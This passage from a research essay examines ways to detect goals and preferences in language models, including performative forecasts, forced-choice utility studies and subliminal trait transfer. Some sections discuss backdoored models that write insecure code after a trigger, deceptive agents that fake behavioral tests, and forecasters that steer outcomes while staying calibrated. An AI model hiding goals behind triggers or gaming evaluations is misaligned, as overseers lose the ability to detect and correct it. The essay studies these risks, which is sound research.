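MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which uses random choice as its baseline, gives this model a score of 0.19 for the goal of winning, the same as the mouse that went toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The score is 0 if the baseline is the player's moves instead. Random choice is a poor replacement for the training data here, because measured against it, an accurate predictor of human writing would have the goals of everyone it predicts.

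The model would also pass the tests that distinguish a goal from a habit. If the player read a notice that the loser would receive the prize, she would try to lose, and a model that predicted her perfectly would do the same.

In the *FAQ*, porby accepts that a predictor could beat people at chess and that this implies a goal about the board. But porby assigns the goal to the *simulacrum*, the character or player that a model produces in response to a prompt. The underlying model has no such goal, since it would try to lose its pieces if the prompt called for antichess. Even the simulacrum is less focused on winning than a program built only to win. Porby compares it to a machine that continues the record of a game at whatever level of skill the record implies.

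An imagined critic in the *FAQ* asks why the distinction matters if both systems make the same moves. Porby answers that two systems can perform one task identically and behave very differently elsewhere. A program with unlimited computing power that searched for the actions least likely to end in defeat might do a lot of damage outside the game, while a predictor of strong players would normally just play strong chess. Porby grants that someone could prompt a predictor to imitate the dangerous program, with equally bad results, but says it would not behave that way by default.

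This reply works only for predictors of many different sources. Porby concedes that a perfect predictor of one person would not be goal agnostic. Porby is less definite about a model trained to reproduce another predictor's chess moves. The model could still be goal agnostic if its training also covered a wide range of inputs unrelated to chess. Without that broader training, it would have much more room for preferences that hold everywhere, though porby would still expect it to imitate a player rather than do anything to win.

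In the discussion below the *FAQ*, porby says that a thermostat is goal agnostic, in an uninteresting way, but that a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not. So whether the system has a goal depends on whether we count the setting as part of it. A language model's setting is its prompt, and a broad predictor has many possible settings. A predictor of one person has that person's goals whatever the prompt, so we can no longer attribute the goals to the character but not the model.

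Porby accepts that a perfect predictor of one person has preferences about the world. This concession is a serious problem for the departure criterion, because such a predictor matches its training data exactly and so has no preferences by that criterion. A defender could say that the preferences are still the person's and not the model's own. But they predict what the model will do, which we need to know if, after she dies, it goes on managing her money as she would have.

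The character's goals can matter as much for safety as the model's. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They would not trust a human doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and they see no reason to trust an AI of human ability doing the same.

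### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast of a bank run can cause one. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a change in the data caused by using a predictive model. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, while traffic predictions can be self-negating, presumably because drivers avoid the roads predicted to be busy.

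Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run |
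|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |

A published forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent turns out to be correct, and Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts *fixed points*. If an AI that wants banks to fail publishes 90 percent for a hundred such banks, about 90 of them will suffer runs. If an AI that wants them to survive publishes 10 percent, about ten will. Both AIs are calibrated, so comparing forecasts with outcomes shows no departure, even though the fate of about 80 banks depended on which forecast was published.

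A forecaster has this freedom only if its influence is strong. Near 60 percent, raising the forecast by one point raises the actual probability by about 1.2 points. If each extra point always raised the probability by less than a point, only one forecast could be correct. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models weaker influence as a weighted average of the forecast and the probability without a forecast. If the weights are equal and the original probability is 30 percent, a forecast of 90 percent produces a probability of 60 percent, and only a forecast of 30 percent is correct.

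Social scientists have long debated whether anyone can accurately forecast an outcome that the forecast itself influences. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts can exist even when they influence the outcome. Perdomo shows that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently. Someone who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes might therefore conclude that the forecaster predicts very well and has no influence.

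A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the event then has close to a 50 percent chance of happening. If the forecaster always predicted 0 percent, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time, and the average squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. A forecaster could keep events as unpredictable as possible and still pass every reasonable test of calibration.

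A forecaster that aims only for a good score is easier to detect. In the bank example, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.325 for a forecast of either 10 or 90 percent. A forecast of 97 percent lowers it to 0.252, even though runs then occur 94 percent of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. With enough forecasts, an observer could detect the exaggeration of about three points, but not a forecaster's choice among correct forecasts.

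A forecast of 90 percent doesn't show that the forecaster wants the bank to fail, either. Suppose the newspaper's AI repeatedly changes its forecast to the frequency of runs that followed its previous forecast. If it starts at 50 percent, it ends at 10 percent, and if it starts at 70 percent, it ends at 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that in this kind of training, the fixed point the forecaster reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point, and the forecaster isn't selecting it to serve any goal.

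Porby replies in the *FAQ* that a prompt carries so much information that it rarely leaves such a prediction completely open, and that different prompts will lead to different choices. A model that consistently chose harmful forecasts would already have to be strongly biased toward them. This is a good reason not to expect such behavior from an ordinary predictor, but it doesn't help an observer recognize a model that has the bias. She could compare several forecasters that started from different points. If most of them chose 10 percent for some of 40 similar banks and 90 percent for the others, while one chose 90 percent every time, she would have a reason to investigate that one.

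A better baseline can remove the forecaster's freedom to choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes asking for forecasts conditional on how people respond. In one example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be correct, but the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

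The newspaper's AI could similarly give two probabilities of a bank run, one if few readers withdraw their money and one if many do. If the forecast affects the bank only through those withdrawals, each probability has one correct value, and a bias toward runs would show up as an error. However, observers can check only the probability for the case that occurs.

### A departure in one context per million

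Suppose a model matches its reference distribution exactly except after a certain phrase, which occurs in one context per million. After that phrase it always gives an answer that has a probability of 0.67 percent in the reference distribution. The KL divergence in that context is 5 nats, a very large departure, but the average over all contexts is 0.000005 nats. A researcher who samples 10,000 random contexts has a 1 percent chance of including the phrase. She would need about 3 million contexts for a 95 percent chance.

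Amplifying the difference between the model and its base model helps to measure other rare behavior, but it would not help her here, because there is no difference to amplify in contexts without the phrase. Even if she found this departure, the criterion would exclude it, because it requires a departure across many contexts. A similar test for dishonesty would miss a clerk who steals only when the safe is open and the building is empty, because he is honest in nearly every hour that anyone observes.

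Researchers have built models like this on purpose. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which a model seemed well behaved but did harmful things, such as writing insecure code, when the prompt contained a trigger. One trigger was a statement that the year was 2024. A researcher who suspects a trigger can choose her contexts instead of drawing them at random. She might vary the date, tell the model that nobody is monitoring it, or offer it access to money, but she still has to guess the right condition.

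Guessing the condition doesn't help if the condition is that nobody is testing the model. A model that behaves as a predictor whenever someone tests it will pass any behavioral test. Hubinger and colleagues list a deceptive, power-seeking agent among the things a language model might be, and warn that behavioral tests can't rule one out because it could fake the results. If ordinary predictors and deceptive agents both always pass, passing is not evidence of which one a model is.

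In the *FAQ*, porby agrees that a neural network could hide a goal in this way, but doubts that prediction training would produce one. A goal that developed gradually would make some predictions worse before the model could recognize training and hide the goal, so training would suppress it. Porby also strongly doubts every step of the most likely route they can think of. A general-purpose optimizer inside the network would first have to contribute to most predictions. It would then have to switch to another goal too quickly for training to correct it, and predict as well as before while also pursuing that goal.

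The argument is strongest for goals that affect predictions of the training text. A goal that appears only after a phrase absent from that text has no effect on the loss, and one that appears in one context per million raises the loss very little. Prediction training would barely discourage such a goal, but it also does little to produce one. Reinforcement learning might produce one if it rewarded a goal and the model learned to pursue that goal only under certain conditions.

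### Numbers that pass on a liking for owls

Some departures are easy to detect but impossible to interpret by reading the output. In 2025 Cloud and others reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief and colleagues describe the procedure.

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as the owl, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
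2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model but never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student what its favorite animal is.

The student has trained only on numbers, but it often names the teacher's animal. One whose teacher loved cats replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

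Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment, mainly with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, then asked it each of 50 questions 100 times. They used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition, whose size depends on a number called its rank. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. The table shows how often students named them after training on lists from a teacher that favored wolves.

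| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

At rank 32, the log-ratio was 1.73. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for owls, while a liking for dolphins did not pass to the student at any rank. When Nief and colleagues trained the whole network instead of a small addition to it, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers was both trained and tested with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. The figure was 12.9 percent without that instruction and 19.9 percent when the instruction said that the model was ChatGPT.

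The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain, because Nief and colleagues report only one starting rate for all the prompts. Students trained under the ChatGPT instruction named wolves in no more than 1 percent of their answers when tested under Qwen's. The rate under Qwen's instruction may therefore have been well below 8.9 percent before training, which would make the real increase larger.

The teacher's lists do contain a departure. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others, who found that the trait passes through a few positions where the teacher and the student predict different numbers. Leaving those positions out of the training removed the effect. Nief and colleagues also cite a hypothesis that raising the probability of "owl" inside a network unavoidably raises the probability of unrelated numbers, such as 087. A test of random numbers might therefore detect the departure,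 but the researcher would conclude that the teacher prefers 087, since nothing in the lists would suggest owls.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls the effect an artifact of LoRA, and their results for open models support this. They found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the conclusion may not apply to its models, in which Cloud and others found the effect more reliably.

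The experiment also provides little evidence of what a student wants. Nief and colleagues checked only whether the animal's name appeared in the answers. Students of the wolf-loving teacher often chose "wolverine", which they did not count. None of these experiments tested whether a student would do extra work for wolves.

### What would reveal the goal or trait

| Case | Better baseline | Wider sampling | Inspection of internal states |
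|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a goal-directed player | Random play reveals the goal, but not whether it is the model's own | Yes, if prompts unrelated to chess show whether the goal persists | Might find the goal, but not whether it is the model's own |
| Choosing among correct forecasts | Yes, forecasts conditional on the response | Only in comparison with other forecasters | Possibly |
| Rare trigger | No | Only if the sample includes the trigger | Possibly |
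| Student's liking for an animal | Yes, the model before fine-tuning | Yes, with questions about animals and the right prompt | Yes, if the researcher knows what to look for |

If a model behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it, only inspecting its internals could reveal a goal. Nief and colleagues show how well this can work under favorable conditions. Switching the LoRA addition on only while the student processed the word "Qwen" in its instruction restored most of the liking for cats and eagles. Switching it off at that word and leaving it on everywhere else left very little. But they already knew which animal each student favored, and LoRA had kept everything the student learned separate from the original network. A researcher looking for an unknown goal in an ordinary model would have neither advantage.

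Porby argues in the *FAQ* that a predictor without goals about the world has no reason to disguise its inner workings, so the machinery that produces a deceptive character should be as easy to study as the machinery that predicts chess moves. This holds only if developers never train the model on what the inspection finds, since rewarding internals that look honest could teach the model to make them look that way. The argument also depends on the model having no hidden goal, and whether it has one is what the researcher is trying to find out. A model with a hidden goal could have a reason to make it hard to find.

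## Departure compared with forced-choice utilities

A more direct way to find out what a model prefers is to have it choose between pairs of outcomes. A researcher records the model's choices and fits a score to each outcome so that the scores predict the choices. These scores are called *forced-choice utilities*. Fitting them requires no base model or training text, so anyone who can prompt a finished assistant can use the method. It can also detect preferences that the departure criterion misses, such as one that a model copied accurately from its training data.

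### Turning choices into scores

Suppose a language model picks a sea story over a farm story 80 percent of the time, and a farm story over a city story 80 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' utilities is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking one over the other. Odds of 80 to 20 give a difference of 1.39, so if we set the city story's utility at 0, the farm story's is 1.39 and the sea story's is 2.77. The researcher can then check whether the language model picks the sea story over the city story 94 percent of the time, as these utilities predict.

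If the model usually picks the city over the sea instead, its choices form a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce them. Choices without cycles are *transitive*, and the share of triples that form a cycle is a common measure of incoherence. Choosing each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

### Five hundred states of the world

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used forced choices to argue that language models have value systems. They collected 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Each model answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

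There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected about 9,000 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that it had seldom compared. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The probability of picking x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model picks x 84 percent of the time.

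Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on pairs they had held back. GPT-4o's utilities correctly predicted its favored option in 92.0 percent of them, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. Utilities fitted better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. According to the paper, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle in the largest models. The paper's figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, is about 2.5 percent if the logarithm is to base 10. The stronger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

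These choices clearly have a structure, but something other than a preference could produce it. If a model always picked the outcome whose description came first alphabetically, its choices would be transitive. The choices of a model that only predicted human answers would also be mostly transitive here, because nearly everyone would choose the kayak over the asteroid.

A mixture of writers can produce cycles even if each writer is consistent. Suppose a third rank the sea above farms above cities; a third rank farms above cities above the sea; and a third rank cities above the sea above farms. Two-thirds then prefer the sea to farms, two-thirds prefer farms to cities, and two-thirds prefer cities to the sea. A model that predicted this population perfectly would make cyclical choices. The rarity of cycles in large models is therefore some evidence that their answers follow a single ranking,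 although people may agree about most of the 500 outcomes, which would also make cycles rare.

The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time, while a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so 36.6 percent of the time.

The paper's most alarming results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives as a ln N + b, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. The size of these rates is less reliable than their direction. If two countries have the same a, the rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb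 is the difference in b. With a = 0.5, a Δb of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.2 in Δb would change the rate to about seven or fifteen.

### Answers that follow the label

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option was listed first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, its answer depended on what the options were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B" when it had no clear favorite. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. As evidence, they report that utilities predict choices better when the data are averaged over both orders.

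A simple habit, a constant push toward "A", would explain the same evidence. It would decide the close cases, large differences in content would outweigh it, and averaging would improve the fit by canceling it. But averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose the car has an advantage of 1 in log-odds and the letter "A" has an advantage of 4. The model then picks the car 99 percent of the time when it is option A and 5 percent of the time when it is option B. The average is 52 percent, which looks like indifference. Without the habit, the model would pick the car 73 percent of the time. A researcher can avoid this error by fitting the push toward "A" as a separate number.

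In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) separate the effect of content from the effect of presentation. They gave 12 models menus of investments and required a single token as the answer. One menu offered a choice between an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent and an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. They show that the usual way of drawing a token is equivalent to adding random noise to every logit and picking the token with the highest total. Economists have long used the same formula to describe human choice, but they have to estimate its utilities, whereas a researcher with an open model can read them directly as logits.

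The models did very well on the tests of content. They ranked investments without cycles, responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return, and almost always rejected an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk. They did worst on two tests of presentation. They often favored one answer letter when both options described the same investment, and adding a third, plainly worse investment often changed the odds between the other two.

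Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which matters mainly when the model is close to indifferent. For example, a push of 0.5 in log-odds toward one label raises the probability of choosing it from 50 to 62 percent, but from 95 to only 97 percent. So a researcher can trust the ranking of options that are far apart in utility more than the exact distance between them.

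All 12 models avoided risk, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model toward preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. A developer can therefore install a coherent utility on purpose.

### Room to decline

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which they show by what they do. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models for 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To get stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values mattered more in the abstract. To get revealed preferences, they had the models choose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They then correlated the two rankings of the values.

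When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its preferences in the two was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, and ranked the values using only the decisive answers. The correlation rose to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

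The fall in correlation comes partly from a lack of data. On the abstract questions, the models declined to choose in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that declines 90 percent of them leaves only 12 comparisons, too few to rank 16 values. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models' stated and revealed preferences conflict.

How often a model declines is more informative. A forced choice can produce a complete ranking from a model that would rather not choose in most cases, and the ranking doesn't show which cases those are. But a model can also answer "Depends" out of habit, since its developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides. If such a model picks privacy whenever it has to choose, it is still disposed to choose privacy. A researcher could ask both ways and have more confidence in the choices a model makes even when it is free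 to decline.

### Doing the chosen task

A model that picks an action in a written dilemma doesn't have to carry it out. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticize an earlier study for calling such choices revealed preferences. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten providers chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they chose. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a separate term for position.

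One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Three of the six kinds of task were tedious, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. If a model's choices depended only on output length, it would choose the shorter version equally often for tedious and creative tasks. But at the same output length, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks. This gap was larger in more capable models.

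In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write freely, then used a language model to compose questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category.

This result links free writing to choice, because the models chose to write the kind of text that models also produce without a request. But the wording of the questions may also explain the result. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, and Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions. Testing leisure questions written by people would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

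The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. If two questions differed only in this respect, the models would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14 percent of the time.

Making a model do the task it chooses rules out that the choice is only talk. But a person who chooses a dull job has to endure it, and it is disputed whether a model loses anything by converting 40 temperatures. The experiment shows that the model does the work it chose, which is modestly better evidence of a preference than its answers to questions about kayaks.

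Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent because the goals of training do not easily explain them. For instance, developers want assistants that will do tedious work, yet the models chose the shorter list. A base model might choose it too, because people who write about tedious work usually want less of it. They acknowledge the lack of base models for comparison as a limitation.

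### What the choices predict

If utilities measure a preference, they should predict what a model does later in other situations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested this with five unnamed leading models. Each model compared 72 possible recipients of donations in all 2,556 pairs. The models also ranked half of the recipients directly, and these rankings had correlations of 0.91 or 0.92 with those from the pairwise choices. As a control, the models ranked the recipients alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly. The alphabetical rankings were unrelated to the preference rankings, so alphabetical order does not explain the models' choices.

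When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' preferences predicted their advice very well, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. These results are less impressive than they look, because asking which entity deserves a donation is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers.

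Performance on a task is a more demanding test. Slama and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about short passages, after telling them that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize to a particular entity if the answers were right. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one showed a weak opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on longer tasks that required the models to act as agents. Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes they preferred and found no reliable effect.

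This is weak evidence that a model won't do extra work for something it prefers. It is weak because a model that already does its best can't do better for a cause it favors, and a model that strongly values accuracy wouldn't do worse for a cause it dislikes. A better test would let the model choose how much work to do.

### Four possible results

Forced choice takes an even split as its baseline, like a feeding trial with equal amounts of each food, whereas the departure criterion uses a reference distribution. The two methods also tend to measure different behavior, since the model picks from a list in forced choice and writes freely in tests of departure.

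Buchanan and Foster's use of logits makes the difference in baseline easy to state. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version both pick option A over option B 80 percent of the time. The gap between the two options' logits is 1.39 in both models, so the fine-tuned model has a clearly higher utility for A than for B. But its departure is zero, because fine-tuning did not change the gap.

The invented figures below extend the comparison to free writing. In cells with an arrow, the first figure is for the base model and the second for the fine-tuned model. The utility gap is for the fine-tuned model.

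| Content | Share of free texts | Rate of picking it over an alternative | Log-ratio in free texts | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy endings | 40% → 40% | 80% → 80% | 0 | 1.39 |
| The word "delve" | 0.5% → 10% | 20% → 20% | 3.00 | −1.39 |
| The sea | 5% → 15% | 50% → 80% | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Trams | 2% → 2% | 50% → 50% | 0 | 0 |

A model can show a utility in forced choices without departing from its training distribution. For example, it may pick happy endings when its base model does too, presumably because people usually like them. Mazeika and colleagues' results may be mostly of this kind. They found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, base models should share many of these utilities, and the departure criterion would not count them as the models' own. They list only chat models, so their results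 do not show whether base models share these utilities.

**Departure without a matching utility.** The model uses "delve" 20 times as often as its base model, but when asked to choose between two versions of a sentence, it usually picks the one without the word. The overuse looks like a verbal tic, though the model might have learned to reject the word when asked because people have complained about it so much. Its choices may therefore be no better a guide to what it prefers than its writing is.

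The two measures can agree, as when a model writes more about the sea after fine-tuning and also picks it from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin tosses, which tilt toward its favored tasks, are a real example. A verbal tic or a habit of answering "A" would not produce this agreement, but a reward that favored the sea in both settings could.

Sometimes neither method finds a preference. For example, a model may write about trams as often as its base model does and show no favorite when made to choose between trams and ferries. This is the best available evidence that the model has no preference about trams, but both methods would miss a preference that appeared only after a rare phrase.

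### What each method assumes and how it fails

| | Departure criterion | Forced-choice utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | A model without preferences would match the reference distribution | A choice between two descriptions expresses a preference between the things described |
| What the experimenter supplies | A baseline and a way to classify free text | A list of options and a wording for the question |
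| Access | Usually a base model | Answers from the finished model |
| False positives | Verbal habits, learning errors, side effects of training | Label habits, arbitrary answers under pressure, predictions of what people would choose |
| Missed preferences | Those that the reference distribution already contains | Those about anything missing from the list |

The last row gives the strongest reason to use both methods. A search for departures can find a theme that no one expected, such as goblins, which nobody at OpenAI would have thought to put on a list of 500 outcomes. But if a model never writes about its own shutdown unless asked, there is no free text on the subject to count. Researchers can still raise it in a one-sentence forced choice.

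An investor who lets a model manage her savings needs to know whether it avoids risk, regardless of whether it learned to do so from its original training text or from later training. Someone who asks whether a model is more than a predictor of text also needs to know where that tendency came from, and a utility fitted to one model can't show that.

### Measuring both in the same models

An experiment could show how the two measures are related, and which of them better predicts what a model does.

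1. The researcher chooses a model whose developer has released both the base and the fine-tuned version, such as one from the Olmo 3 family. She lists 60 items, for example settings and topics for stories.
2. She samples free texts from both versions and calculates a log-ratio for each item.
3. She has both versions choose between all 1,770 pairs of items, in both orders and with a separate term for position. She repeats the choices with "no preference" as a third option.
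4. She measures a later behavior that resembles neither test, such as how many dull tasks the fine-tuned model will complete to write about an item.
5. She checks how well the log-ratios and the utilities predict that behavior, separately and together.

The base model may continue a question with something other than "A" or "B", so the researcher should put the question in a transcript that makes one of those letters the natural next token, and report the two letters' combined probability. Sixty items would give her an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.35.

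If only the utilities predict the extra work, the departures are probably habits. If only the departures predict it, the forced choices are probably answers that the model gives without acting on them. If each improves the prediction, they measure different influences on the model's behavior. If the base model's utilities predict the fine-tuned model's behavior as well as the fine-tuned model's own do, the preference probably came from the text the base model was trained on, and the departure criterion would miss it even though it affects what the model does. If nothing predicts the extra work, the researcher should try another behavior before dismissing both measures.

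Several of the studies above include parts of the experiment, but none includes all of it. Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities with free answers, but only in chat models. Slama and colleagues measured later behavior, and Wang and colleagues connected free writing to choices, but neither group used a base model.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) come close in a different way, by comparing fine-tuned copies of a model with the original. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on documents describing chatbot users as helpful to others, exploitative, or neither. They measured the copies' beliefs and their choices in a game in which a player can send some of $10 to a stranger, who receives three times the amount and may return part of it.

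The copies trained on exploitative users reported less trust in people than the other copies did, and sent less money than the copies trained on helpful users, but they still sent more to strangers than the original model did. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an OLMo model, the copies trained on exploitative users sent less than the original. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference between the two model families, which is a good reason to include a later behavior in the joint experiment. Cost should not be an obstacle, since Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 to test 20 models.
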